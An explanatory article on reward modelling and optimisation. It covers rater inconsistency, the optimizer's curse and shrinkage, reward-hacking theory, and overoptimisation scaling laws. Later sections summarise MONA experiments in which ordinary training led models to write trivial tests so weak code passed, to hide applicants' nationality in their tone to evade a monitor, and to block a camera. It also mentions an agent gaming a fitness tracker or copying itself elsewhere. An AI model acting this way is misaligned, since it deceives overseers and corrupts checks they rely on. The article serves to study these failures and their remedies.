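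The ranges were also useful for choosing cautiously. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into misbehaving, a standard reward model scored the harmful answer above the safe one 25% of the time. One version of the new model did so 32% of the time, but only 13% when the researchers scored each answer near the bottom of its range. That version's accuracy on ordinary questions was 66%, compared with 68% for the standard model.

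### How the question affects the answer

All these methods assume that a person's answers reflect a reasonably stable preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for cases where the same rater scored the same or similar material more than once. In PRISM, a data set of chatbot conversation ratings, 136 of 683 near-identical pairs received scores at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. One rater gave the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions.

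A greeting gives a rater little to judge, so such errors may not matter much. Inconsistent judgments of harm are more worrying. In a second data set, PluriHarms, one rater gave a harm score of 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls, but gave 0 to an equivalent request that was worded differently. The scores differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of 281 comparisons of equivalent requests.

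Removing the less consistent raters changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of requests. These raters gave harm scores about 13 points lower on average, which Ghafouri and colleagues take as evidence that the errors favour leniency and won't average out. The scale could explain part of the difference, because a rater who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues also leave open whether removing these raters would produce a better reward model.

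Close decisions are especially unreliable. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten raters repeated their comparisons after three days. Their judgments that one answer was "slightly better" were so inconsistent that the researchers used only the "much better" judgments to test their models. This complicates the use of the Bradley–Terry model, which estimates the size of a preference from the pairs on which choices vary. Clear preferences are more consistent but provide little information about size.

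Raters may not notice when someone changes their answer. In an experiment for *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), 50 raters compared AI-written texts, and the researchers switched four of each rater's choices. Thirty-nine raters noticed none of the switches. Some raters who missed a switch justified the answer they had rejected, while others gave reasons that fitted their original choice, which suggests that the original choice had some basis.

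The format of the question also affects people's judgments. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), five experts judged the same paintings by comparing pairs and by giving scores from 1 to 5. The experts agreed with one another more when they compared pairs, particularly on subjective qualities. But the scores derived from those comparisons had arbitrary units, which made them unusable for comparing paintings from different categories. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) cites earlier findings that ratings and rankings imply inconsistent preferences among both human and AI raters.

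In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) studied how question format affects the answers of 24 language models. For every pair among 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, they asked each model which value should generally take priority. They then gave it 3,000 dilemmas in which each action supported certain values. They ranked the values once from the model's stated preferences and once from its choices. The settings made each model's answers nearly repeatable, so random variation does not explain the results.

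When every question required a choice between two options, the correlation between the rankings varied widely from model to model. For Llama 3.1 405B it was about 0.2, but it rose to about 0.7 when the model could also answer "equal" or "it depends" to the general questions. When models could give those answers to the dilemmas too, many of the correlations fell to around zero or below.

The last result shows how much a measured preference can depend on the available answers, but not that the models act against their stated values. The dilemmas were hypothetical, so even the "revealed" preferences were answers to questions. Mahajan and colleagues also left neutral answers out of the rankings, and some models answered neutrally so often that few decisive choices remained. A forced choice, however, hides whether the options were comparable at all.

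### Improving the estimates

One way to handle unreliable choices is to model people's mistakes better. Many programs use a model in which a person chooses each option with a probability proportional to e^(β × expected utility). When β is 0, all options are equally likely, and when it is very large, the person almost always picks the best one. The Bradley–Terry model is the special case with two options, each with a certain outcome, and a β of 1.

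In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) object that this formula treats human mistakes as noise, when they are systematic. They recommend assuming that people make sensible use of limited time, memory and computing power. A program built on this assumption can infer a goal from a failed plan and give more weight to decisions that people thought about for longer. If the manager picks plan C in a minute between appointments, the choice is weak evidence about the value of the records.

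This assumption also makes the perverse manager implausible, since someone with sensible methods would not pick the worst option every time. But it is an assumption about people and can be wrong. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also argue that people construct preferences from their reasons and values. If the manager had no view about a 3% or 6% risk until the analyst asked, the error model may have no earlier preference to recover.

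A program can also choose its questions more carefully. *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (2026) treats a thumbs-up and a pairwise comparison as evidence about the same underlying utility, and combines the two adaptively. In the clinic, to choose between plans B and C, the program needs to ask only whether the manager would accept a 4.8% chance of losing the records to get 100 instead of a certain 70. It should choose plan C if the manager says yes, and plan B otherwise.

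If the manager answers this question wrongly 20% of the time, asking three times and taking the majority answer reduces the error rate to about 10%, assuming the mistakes are independent. But a misleading question will probably mislead the manager again, so the analyst should vary the wording.

Finally, a planner can keep several possible utility functions and give each a probability. This makes it more cautious about disasters. If the manager's acceptable risk is equally likely to be 1% or 6%, losing the records has a utility of either −2900 or −400, averaging −1650. Using the midpoint risk of 3.5% instead would give only about −757. Keeping the possibilities separate also lets the planner calculate whether another question is worth asking.

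The average depends on how the planner puts the candidate functions on a common scale. Suppose it gives a 70% probability to a utility of −400 for losing the records and 30% to −1000, with 70 and 100 fixed as before. The average is −580, so plan C scores 63.5, below plan B's 64. But each function has its own arbitrary zero and unit, so a programmer could instead rescale both to run from 0 for losing the records to 100 for a successful new system. Plan B then averages 93.98 and plan C 94.03, so the planner now prefers C without having learned anything new about the manager.

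## Why the plan with the highest estimate tends to disappoint

Even with a settled utility function, a planner can only estimate how good each plan is. Some estimates are too high and some too low, and a plan is more likely to rank highest if its estimate is too high. The chosen plan therefore tends to be worse than estimated. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* and showed that it occurs even when the estimates are unbiased, meaning that each plan's estimate would be right on average if the planner repeated its analysis many times.

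### The optimizer's curse

Suppose three plans are all worth exactly 0, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The estimate for any one plan averages 0, but the highest of the three averages 0.85. The plan with the highest estimate is therefore worth 0.85 less than estimated, on average. With thirty plans, this expected disappointment is about 2, according to *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It*, because a larger set is more likely to contain a very large overestimate.

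The chosen plan's estimate is at least as high as the estimate for the plan that is really best. The best plan's estimate is right on average, so the chosen plan's estimate must average at least the best plan's true value. The chosen plan can't be worth more than the best plan, so on average its estimate is at least as high as its true value. This holds whatever the shape of the errors and whether or not they are independent.

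The size of the effect depends on how far apart the plans are compared with the errors. Suppose the clinic's plans really are worth 54, 59.3 and 64, which are about 5 points apart, and the planner estimates each with some error:

| Standard deviation of the errors | Gap between plans, in standard deviations | Expected disappointment | Chance of choosing the best plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 points | 0.2 | 0.84 × 25 = 21 points | 42% |
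| 5 points | 1.0 | 0.54 × 5 = 2.7 points | 73% |
| 2.5 points | 2.0 | 0.21 × 2.5 = 0.5 points | 92% |

These figures use Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction. An error in their simulation made the original paper report 0.22 instead of 0.54 for a gap of one standard deviation, which greatly understated the curse.

If all the errors are equally large and the planner knows nothing else about the plans, the highest estimate is still the best guide to choosing a plan. The overestimate does harm when the manager compares the chosen plan with something more certain, such as the project's price or a plan the clinic has carried out before.

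### Shrinking the estimates

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with what the planner believed before the analysis. Suppose that, before the analysis, the planner's beliefs about a plan's true value μ follow a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation s. The analysis then gives an estimate V, which equals μ plus a normal error with standard deviation e. By Bayes' rule, the probability density of μ given V is proportional to

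e^(−(μ − m)² / 2s² − (V − μ)² / 2e²)

This is another normal distribution, so its mean is at its peak, where (μ − m)/s² = (V − μ)/e². Solving for μ gives the corrected estimate:

corrected estimate = m + (V − m) × s² / (s² + e²)

The correction moves every estimate towards m, and unreliable estimates further, so it can change which plan ranks first. Suppose software projects at similar clinics have been worth 45 on average, with a standard deviation of 5. The planner estimates a routine upgrade at 50 with an error of 2, and a novel redesign at 60 with an error of 20. For the upgrade, the fraction is 25/29, so the corrected estimate is 45 + 5 × 0.86 = 49.3. For the redesign, it is 25/425, which gives 45 + 15 × 0.059 = 45.9. The upgrade now ranks higher by more than three points.

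The correction removes the expected disappointment if the assumptions are right. The corrected estimate is the average true value of plans that receive that raw estimate. The planner chooses using only the estimates, so its choice gives no further information about the chosen plan's value.

A reader's comment on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* uses ten boxes of gold coins to show how the option with the highest estimate can be worse than one with a lower estimate. The label on the first box says 50 and is very reliable. The labels on the other nine range from 36 to 60, and each is off by the difference between two rolls of a 20-sided die. Someone who trusts the labels picks the box marked 60, but each of those nine boxes contains 45 coins.

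### Priors, shared errors and rare disasters

The correction depends on the prior, the distribution of values that the planner assumes before its analysis. In the software example, the upgrade has the higher corrected estimate only if the assumed standard deviation of project values is below about 14. If it is 20, the redesign's corrected estimate is 52.5 and the upgrade's is just under 50. A manager who thinks that novel projects vary more than past ones can reasonably reject the corrected ranking.

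With many comparable options, the planner can estimate the prior from the estimates themselves, which statisticians call hierarchical modelling. The nine unreliable labels have a standard deviation of about 8.5, and the dice alone would produce a little over 8. Almost all the variation is therefore error, so the best guess for each of these boxes is close to their average label, 48.6, and the box marked 50 is the right choice. Hierarchical modelling works poorly for the clinic, because three estimates give little information about how much plans vary, and someone has to judge which past projects resemble a plan that nobody has tried.

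Another commenter objected that the correction merely produces new estimates, which are subject to the same curse. The objection is wrong if the planner knows the prior and the size of the errors. If the planner has to guess them, the objection is partly right, because it will favour plans whose errors it has underestimated.

Errors can also be correlated. If three quarters of each error's variance is common to all three plans in the first example, the expected disappointment falls from 0.85 to about 0.42, because an error that raises every estimate equally can't affect the choice. But an error that only some plans share can be worse than an independent one. If a planner overrates all ready-made software, it will keep choosing ready-made software however many of these products it compares, and a prior estimated from its scores for them will contain the same error.

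The formula also assumes that very large errors are extremely rare. If they are more common, then beyond some point a higher estimate can lower a plan's corrected value. Suppose estimates usually have an error of 2, but one in a hundred comes from a faulty spreadsheet and has an error of 50. With the same prior as before, an estimate of 55 is probably sound, and its corrected value is 53.6. An estimate of 75 almost certainly comes from the faulty spreadsheet, so its corrected value is only 45.3.

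Rare disasters produce a different pattern of errors. Suppose plan C has a 1% chance of destroying the records, and the planner estimates this risk from 50 past installations. There is a 61% chance that none of them destroyed the records, in which case the planner sets the risk at zero, scores plan C at 70 and chooses it over plan B. Otherwise it sees at least one disaster, scores plan C below 50 and chooses plan B. The planner's estimate of the risk is unbiased, yet the chosen plan has an average estimate of 67.6 and an average true value of 61.2, which is less than the 64 it would get by always choosing plan B.

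A prior helps here too. If the manager's earlier knowledge is equivalent to having seen one disaster in 100 installations, then 50 more without a disaster reduce the estimated risk to 1 in 150. Plan C then scores 62.9, so the planner stays with plan B. It would take 79 installations without a disaster to change the choice. But this prior rests on a single imagined disaster, and assuming half a disaster or two disasters instead would give quite different answers.

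### When the model is wrong

Shrinkage corrects for random errors, but a planner's model of the world can also be wrong in the same way every time. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, construct a simple case in which such a model predicts nearly the best possible result, but the actual result is zero.

To put their example in the clinic, let t be the load on the server, from 0 (idle) to 1 (full). The value of running it rises in a straight line from 0 to a maximum, y_max, at load t₀. It then falls in a straight line to 0 at full load, when the server crashes. The planner has unlimited data, spread evenly over all loads, but its model can only be a straight line through the origin, βt. The line that fits best has the slope

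β = E[t × value] / E[t²] = ((1 + t₀) × y_max / 6) / (1/3) = (1 + t₀) × y_max / 2

Because the line rises all the way, the planner runs the server at full load. The predicted value is (1 + t₀) × y_max / 2, and the true value is 0.

If t₀ is 0.99 and y_max is 100, the prediction is 99.5. The model is still accurate by ordinary standards, with a root-mean-square error of 5.8 points over all loads, because it is badly wrong only for loads above 99%. But the planner chooses from exactly that range. Shrinkage would not change the prediction, because the data contain no random error.

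Analysts often guard against overestimates by choosing a policy with a model fitted to half their data and evaluating it with a model fitted to the other half. In this example both halves produce the same line and therefore the same false prediction. Bastani and colleagues also show that a more flexible model can fail in a similar way, even if it could in principle represent the truth. Such models usually include a penalty that pulls predictions towards zero where data are scarce, and an optimiser can exploit the resulting bias.

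Bastani and colleagues tested this in a simulation of refugee resettlement, where several countries use algorithms to choose the city in which each refugee is most likely to find work. In the simulated data, no assignment could do better than a random one, yet the usual evaluation method still showed employment gains of about 60%. Published estimates for real algorithms range from 22% to 75%. They also found 55 papers from ten years of the journal *Management Science* that used a model estimated from data to choose policies. All but two also used a model to evaluate the result, and 35 used the same model for both.

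This doesn't show that the published gains are false. A more reliable method uses only past cases in which the decision happened to match the new policy's recommendation, and gives more weight to cases where that decision was unlikely. Researchers who developed one of the resettlement algorithms have since used such methods to show that it improves employment. The approach needs past decisions that were partly random, with known probabilities, so it can't evaluate a plan that is unlike anything in the records.

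### Proxies that can never mislead

Skalse, Howe and colleagues proved in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) that it is almost always impossible to find a proxy that is simpler than the true utility function but never misleads an optimiser. They call a proxy hackable if it ranks at least one pair of policies in the opposite order to the true reward. If the possible policies include all those that choose actions at random with some probability, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two reward functions is trivial, meaning it rates all policies equally.

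Random policies matter because a proxy can rank the clinic's plans correctly and still misrank a policy that chooses between them at random. For example, a proxy might score plans A, C and B at 50, 58 and 60 when their true values are 54, 59.3 and 64. A policy that picks plan B with probability 0.6 and plan A otherwise has a true value of 60, which is better than plan C, but a proxy score of 56, which is worse. The same reversal occurs whenever the probability of picking B is between 0.53 and 0.8. To rule out every such reversal, the proxy must preserve the relative sizes of all the gaps between plans, and it then carries the same information as the true utility function.

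The theorem covers Markov rewards in environments with finitely many states and actions. It still holds if the agent considers only policies that score close to the maximum on the proxy. It fails if the agent chooses from a finite list of policies, because a useful unhackable proxy then always exists. In one of the paper's examples, a person wants a robot to clean three rooms and cares equally about each. A robot that never chooses at random can safely use a proxy that rewards only two of the rooms, because cleaning more of the rewarded rooms never leaves the person worse off. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, since cleaning just the attic scores higher than cleaning both other rooms.

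Skalse and colleagues go further than their theorem when they conclude that learned reward functions are almost certainly hackable and so "cannot be safely optimized". The proxy in the clinic example is hackable, but maximising it still selects plan B, which is in fact the best plan. Their definition of hackability counts every reversal, however small and however unlikely an optimiser is to encounter it. They acknowledge that this is arguably too strict and that a hackable proxy may never cause hacking. The theorem does rule out a guarantee that improving the proxy score will never make things worse, so the designer has to ask how often it will and by how much.

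### Optimising against a reward model

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the first systematic measurements of this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Because human judgments are expensive, they used a large "gold" reward model in place of human raters. They trained smaller proxy reward models on the gold model's choices between answers, optimised a language model against these proxies, and scored the results with the gold model. As optimisation continued, the gold score rose, peaked and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

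They measured the amount of optimisation by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the original policy, which is 0 for an unchanged policy and grows as the new policy concentrates on answers that used to be unlikely. With d as the square root of this divergence, the gold score followed two formulas:

best-of-n sampling: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy, and α sets how quickly the score rises at first. Under the first formula, the score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose that formula using samples of up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more data reduced the damage. A larger policy started from a higher score but peaked at almost the same distance.

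The shrinkage formula partly explains these curves. Gao and colleagues derived it for a proxy equal to the true reward plus independent normal noise. In that case, part of every gain in the proxy score is noise, but the true reward never falls, so the observed fall must have another cause. They attribute it mainly to answers unlike any in the reward model's training data, where its errors are systematic. For example, if longer answers were better in the training data, the model may keep rewarding length when it no longer helps.

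Developers can collect fresh comparisons and retrain the reward model as the policy changes. Gao and colleagues calculated that, under simplifying assumptions, spreading the same distance d over k rounds of retraining adds βd log k to the final score. Going from two rounds to four therefore adds only as much as going from one to two. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, also reports that retraining slows overoptimisation with diminishing gains. Overoptimisation also occurs in methods that train a language model directly on people's comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula fits these methods too.

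The 2022 work didn't find a clear rule for how the amount of preference data affects the peak. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one, based on a model in which the true rewards of different answers are independent and normal with standard deviation σ. M comparisons can involve at most 2M answers, of which a fraction p are relevant to any one prompt. The best of so many answers can be only so far above the average. A policy with a KL divergence of at most K also has a limited advantage over the original one. Together, these limits give

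gain in true reward ≤ σ × √(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

The formula suggests how far to optimise. With 300,000 comparisons and p at 1%, the logarithm is about 8.7, so a divergence much above 8.7 can't raise the ceiling and only adds risk. The formula also implies that adding data has diminishing returns. Once data are the limiting factor, doubling the ceiling requires quadrupling the logarithm, which is like going from a thousand comparisons to a trillion.

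Aouad and colleagues tested the relationship with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, much smaller proxies, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, the square root of log M accounted for 99.2% of the variation in the peak gain, log M for 99.0%, and M itself for 57.1%. Log M fitted slightly better than its square root when the comparisons contained random errors. For the larger proxies without such errors, the square root fitted significantly better. The slow growth is therefore well supported, but its exact form is less certain.

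The theory explains the limit on true reward better than it explains the decline after the peak. The proof that a policy can come within a constant factor of the bound uses the average true reward given all the data as its proxy, which is the ideal form of Smith and Winkler's correction. Maximising that proxy never lowers the expected true reward. With real reward models, true reward declines after the peak because the models aren't ideal in this sense.

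### Forecasts and selection by language-model agents

Agents built on language models make errors that add to the curse. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested five models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on software repairs, web searches, a box-pushing puzzle and the management of a simulated warehouse. They recorded each attempt and replayed it to the same model, asking at each step how much more the task would consume in tokens, money or other resources, or whether success had become impossible. In all 20 combinations of model and environment, the model underestimated the remaining resource use more often than it overestimated it.

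The models were also slow to predict failure. In attempts that failed, they still rated success as possible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. Models that were good at the tasks didn't always forecast well. Claude Opus 4.7 solved the most software problems, 71.9%, but in its successful attempts the true remaining cost fell within its predicted range only 30.3% of the time. The forecasts were still useful, because stopping whenever a model rated a task impossible saved 28–64% of the tokens used on failed attempts and lowered the success rate by at most 4.2 percentage points.

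This optimism differs from the optimizer's curse, because the model was forecasting single attempts, not choosing the most promising of several. A planner that compares such forecasts would have both problems. If it underestimates the cost of every step, it will favour plans with many steps, and by choosing the highest score it will then select the plans whose costs it has underestimated most.

The optimizer's curse appears when a coding agent improves another agent. The coding agent repeatedly rewrites the program around a fixed language model, tests each version on a set of tasks, and finally keeps the one with the highest score. Chen, Tian and colleagues (2026) point out in *Belief-Calibrated Optimization* that this is the situation Smith and Winkler described. On all five of their benchmarks, the selected version passed a smaller share of new tasks than of the tasks used to select it.

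Some of that drop could be because the new tasks were harder, but chance alone could produce a large drop. One of the benchmarks, GAIA, had 40 tasks for selection. If a version passes about half of them, its score has a standard deviation of about 8 percentage points from chance alone. With thirty equally good versions and independent errors, the best score would be about 16 points too high. The real effect should be smaller because all versions face the same tasks, so their errors are partly shared.

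Chen and colleagues had the coding agent predict the effect of each change before testing it, and keep a written record of which beliefs had proved right. This should help it distinguish real improvements from lucky scores. The versions it produced passed between 2.2 and 15.2 percentage points more of the new tasks than those of an otherwise identical agent. But on two benchmarks, the researchers reported the best of three versions on the new tasks, so those results are also subject to a small optimizer's curse.

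### What each remedy assumes

Shrinkage requires a prior and the size of each plan's error, whereas a pessimistic planner needs only the error sizes. It subtracts a multiple of the error from each estimate. With a multiple of one, the routine upgrade scores 50 − 2 = 48 and the novel redesign 60 − 20 = 40. Aouad and colleagues recount earlier work proving that a pessimistic policy can succeed where one trained on the plain estimates fails, provided the data cover the relevant behaviour well enough. However, a pessimistic planner rejects unfamiliar plans even when they are good. It also has to identify where its estimates are unreliable. With unlimited data on the server, it would have no uncertainty to subtract and would still choose full load.

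A quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, needs no estimate of the errors. It starts from a base distribution, such as the plans that competent consultants would propose, and picks at random from the best-scoring fraction q instead of taking the top plan. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives a formal definition in which a plan above the cut-off has its base probability divided by q. No plan can become more than 1/q times as likely as before, so the expected amount of any hidden harm can't rise by more than that factor.

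Suppose the consultants would propose 1,000 plans, all equally likely, and the plan with the highest estimate would secretly destroy the records. A maximiser would always choose that plan. A quantilizer with q at 10% would pick at random from the top 100, so it would have a 1% chance of choosing it. Best-of-N sampling has a similar property, because an answer can be chosen only if it is among the N samples, so it is at most N times as likely as under the original policy.

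This guarantee is only as good as the base distribution, and *Embedded Agency* (2019) raises the question of where a trusted distribution would come from. Human proposals are a reasonable source for a clinic's software, but less so for tasks that no human has attempted. The risk also accumulates, since a 1% chance of disaster per decision becomes a 63% chance of at least one disaster over 100 independent decisions. Choosing q is also difficult, and *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) left open how an agent could set its own threshold as it learns.

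Developers more often use a KL penalty, which in effect multiplies each option's probability under a trusted policy by e^(λ × predicted value), where λ is again the strength of optimisation. In the server example, with a random load as the trusted policy, the methods compare as follows:

| Method | Average predicted value | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| Random load | 49.8 | 50 |
| Highest prediction | 99.5 | 0 |
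| Quantilizer, q = 10% | 94.5 | 90.9 |
| Quantilizer, q = 1% | 99.0 | 50 |
| KL penalty, λ = 0.1 | 89.5 | 86 |
| KL penalty, λ = 1 | 98.5 | 63 |
| KL penalty, λ = 10 | 99.4 | 10 |

Moderate optimisation does very well here, even though the model is wrong at the point where its estimate is highest. But the predicted values keep rising as the true ones fall, so the predictions can't be used to choose the right q or λ. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early and gave no better result at a given distance, though they warn that this may depend on their settings.

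Staying close to existing practice also makes an improvement easier to verify. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2025) considers policies chosen from data on partly random past decisions. The policy most likely to show a statistically significant improvement makes only a small change to those decisions. Past that point, policies with a larger expected gain have weaker expected evidence for it. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) rejects a general limit on how strongly an agent optimises, because it would restrict the agent's planning in every situation and reduce performance too much. The server example shows that such a limit can raise performance where the model is bad, although it does reduce performance where the model is good.

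All these methods are weaker if a system causes the errors deliberately. *Embedded Agency* describes this adversarial case, in which a capable system manipulates the proxy, and notes that it is hard to observe until optimisation is already powerful. Gao and colleagues studied models that were too weak to do this, and they caution that their curves may not hold for models that can.

When a trial is easy to run, the planner can test the winning plan before anyone relies on it. Running the server at full load for a minute would show that the prediction is false. If the errors are random, a new, independent estimate of the winning plan is unbiased because it wasn't used to select the plan. Plan C is harder to test because a trial on the real records could destroy them, so the clinic would have to rely on a rehearsal with a copy.

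## Rewarding the plan instead of the result

A developer can train a planner by waiting until someone has carried out a plan and then rewarding the planner for the result. With a plan like C, the first sign of a mistake may be the loss of the patient records. The developer can instead reward the planner for the plan before anyone acts on it, but the reward then depends on someone's forecast or opinion.

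Under outcome-based reward, the planner receives 70 if plan C works and −1000 once someone discovers that the records are gone. Under prediction-based reward, a forecaster or a model of the world estimates what plan C would achieve, and the planner receives 59.3 immediately, whether or not the clinic installs anything. Under approval-based reward, a judge reads the plan and scores how good it seems. A manager who can't see why plan C would work may give it a low score even if a reliable forecaster rates it highly.

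| Reward | Who supplies the estimate | When | How the planner could gain by influencing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome-based | Whoever measures the result | After the plan | By tampering with the measurement, at any time until the result comes in |
| Prediction-based | A forecaster or a model | Before the plan | By finding plans that the forecaster overrates |
| Approval-based | A judge who reads the plan | Before the plan | By making a poor plan look good to the judge |

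David Silver and Richard Sutton favour rewarding outcomes. In a passage quoted in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, they propose a reward function that picks measurements to suit the user's goal. For "improve my fitness", it might combine heart rate, hours of sleep and steps taken, and the user's satisfaction would gradually correct it. The essay replies that an agent could raise the step count by attaching the user's fitness tracker to a paint shaker. The user would presumably object, and the reward function would improve, but only after the agent had carried out its plan. That is too late if the agent has already copied itself to another computer or, in the clinic's case, erased the records.

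### Short-sighted training with far-sighted approval

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, describes a way to train an agent on approval without letting it learn to manipulate later results. The method is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward through an undesired strategy that takes at least two coordinated steps.

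Suppose the clinic's agent first writes the checks that will decide whether a data migration succeeded, and then migrates the data. Easy checks do no harm by themselves, but they let a careless migration pass. An agent trained by ordinary reinforcement learning chooses each action a in situation s to maximise

r(s, a) + expected sum of later rewards

whereas a MONA agent maximises

rᴵ(s, a) + rᴬ(s, a)

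Here rᴵ is the immediate reward, and rᴬ is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. Suppose the overseer gives thorough checks 8 and easy ones 6, and the migration then earns 50 on average with thorough checks and 90 with easy ones. Under ordinary training, thorough checks total 58 and easy ones 96, so the agent learns to use easy checks. Under MONA, only the 8 and the 6 count, so it learns to use thorough ones. The agent can still work towards distant goals, but only because the overseer gives it credit for steps towards them.

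Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA gives the agent no incentive to prepare a trick for later. They draw a causal diagram and count an agent as having an incentive to control something if a path leads from its action, through that thing, to a reward it is maximising. In ordinary reinforcement learning, such paths run through every later situation and reward, but in MONA they end with the current step. The agent can still gain by misleading the overseer about the current action. The proof also doesn't guarantee good behaviour, because an agent might stumble on the first half of a trick or have picked up bad habits elsewhere.

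### Three tests of MONA

The researchers compared the two kinds of training in three settings that made cheating possible. Both agents received the same rewards at each step and differed only in how far into the future rewards counted during training.

In the programming setting, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a problem and then wrote code to pass them. A second copy of the model scored the tests for correctness but not for how much of the problem they covered. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, such as tests that all had the same answer. Its measured reward was high, but its code did badly on a separate set of good tests. The model trained with MONA received less measured reward but wrote better code. The setting is somewhat artificial, because the researchers had told the model to program badly so that training would have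 room to improve it.

In the lending setting, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it based only on the new text. In the invented data, nationality always matched the right decision, while the applicant's cash flow matched it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The ordinary model avoided the penalty and still scored higher than is possible without using nationality. It had learned to hide the information in its tone. In one pair of applications with identical finances, it described the English applicant's finances more critically than the Welsh applicant's. When the researchers swapped only the nationalities, its performance fell sharply. The MONA model's decisions didn't depend on nationality, and it scored about as well as possible without it. In one experiment the researchers accidentally rewarded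 mentions of nationality, and the ordinary model still hid it, so the penalty can't have been the reason.

The last setting is a small grid on which an agent earns 1 for pushing a box into a hole and loses 0.01 for each step. A camera ends the game when it sees a box go in. The game lasts at most 50 steps, so the step penalties total at most 0.5, and an agent can score higher by blocking the camera and pushing in a second box. Agents that looked many steps ahead did this, but the MONA agent didn't. When the researchers added errors to the approval, the agent needed to look further ahead to do the task well, but even with large errors the researchers could find a horizon at which it performed well without cheating.

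### Keeping outcomes out of the approval

Farquhar and colleagues tried to improve the overseer's estimate in the lending setting by observing what followed from each step. For each rewritten application, a frozen copy of the model made the loan decision, and the reward for that decision served as the approval for the rewriting. The agent again learned to signal nationality through its tone, because the frozen copy responded to it. Looking only one step ahead no longer prevented this, since the approval for the first step now depended on the later result.

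Accurate forecasts can cause the same problem. If the overseer asked a prediction market how well a rewritten application would do, traders might notice the hidden signal and correctly forecast a high reward. The overseer would then reward the trick without knowing that it existed, so a better forecaster can make training less safe. Approval protects against such tricks only if the judge, or someone the judge can trust, understands why the plan should work. This requirement is the main practical difference between approval and prediction.

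*RLHS* (2025) argues for the opposite approach, having people judge an AI system's answer after seeing a simulation of what it leads to, because the answer itself can distort a person's forecast. If an assistant tells the manager that plan C is perfectly safe, the manager will probably predict a safe outcome, but a simulated installation could still destroy the simulated records. Farquhar and colleagues accept that hindsight may help against flattery and other one-step tricks, but their lending experiment shows how it can bring back two-step tricks, so they would rather improve the judge by other means. For the clinic, a simulation seems worth the risk if the planner only writes plans and has no part in the steps that follow.

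### What approval costs

An agent trained on a judge's approval can do better than the judge. Suppose the judge is a consultant who would always choose plan A, worth 54, but could finish plan B, worth 64, if somebody else started it. An agent that imitates the consultant gets 54. An agent whose approval for each step is the value the consultant could achieve from there starts plan B and gets 64. Farquhar and colleagues prove that, with accurate approval of this kind, a MONA agent always does at least as well as the judge. If the approval reflects the value of the best possible continuation, the agent's policy is optimal.

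Real judges will miss some good plans. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol, known as Move 37, that top players at first took for a blunder. If one of them had been the judge, they would have marked it down, and an agent trained on their approval would probably never have learned it. In Go this would only make the agent worse, because the rules define winning exactly. Where the reward may be wrong, a judge often can't tell a brilliant strategy from one that exploits the error, so it may be sensible to reject both. Farquhar and colleagues thought that giving up good strategies wasn't yet justified for the systems of early 2025, because developers could usually detect and correct those systems' cheating.

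Later work suggests that a weak judge can make an agent nearly useless. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, returned to the grid with the camera. In the published results, a neural-network agent cheated 91.5% of the time after ordinary training and behaved as intended 99.9% of the time after MONA training with perfect approval. Heath replaced the perfect approval with a learned score, the predicted chance of good behaviour minus the predicted chance of cheating. The best agent never cheated, but it did the intended task only 11.9% of the time. Heath trained it for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and an agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to cheat, so it is unclear whether longer training would make the agent competent or bring the cheating back.

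Developers already train language models on approval of plans that nobody carries out. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) had a model write research plans and rewarded it for the share of items each plan satisfied on a checklist drawn from a published paper. A frozen copy of the model graded the plans using the checklist, which the planner couldn't see. Machine-learning experts preferred the trained model's plans to the original model's for 70% of research goals. Early in the work, training made the plans much longer, because a long plan is more likely to cover each item and AI graders tend to favour length, so the researchers had to impose a strict length limit.

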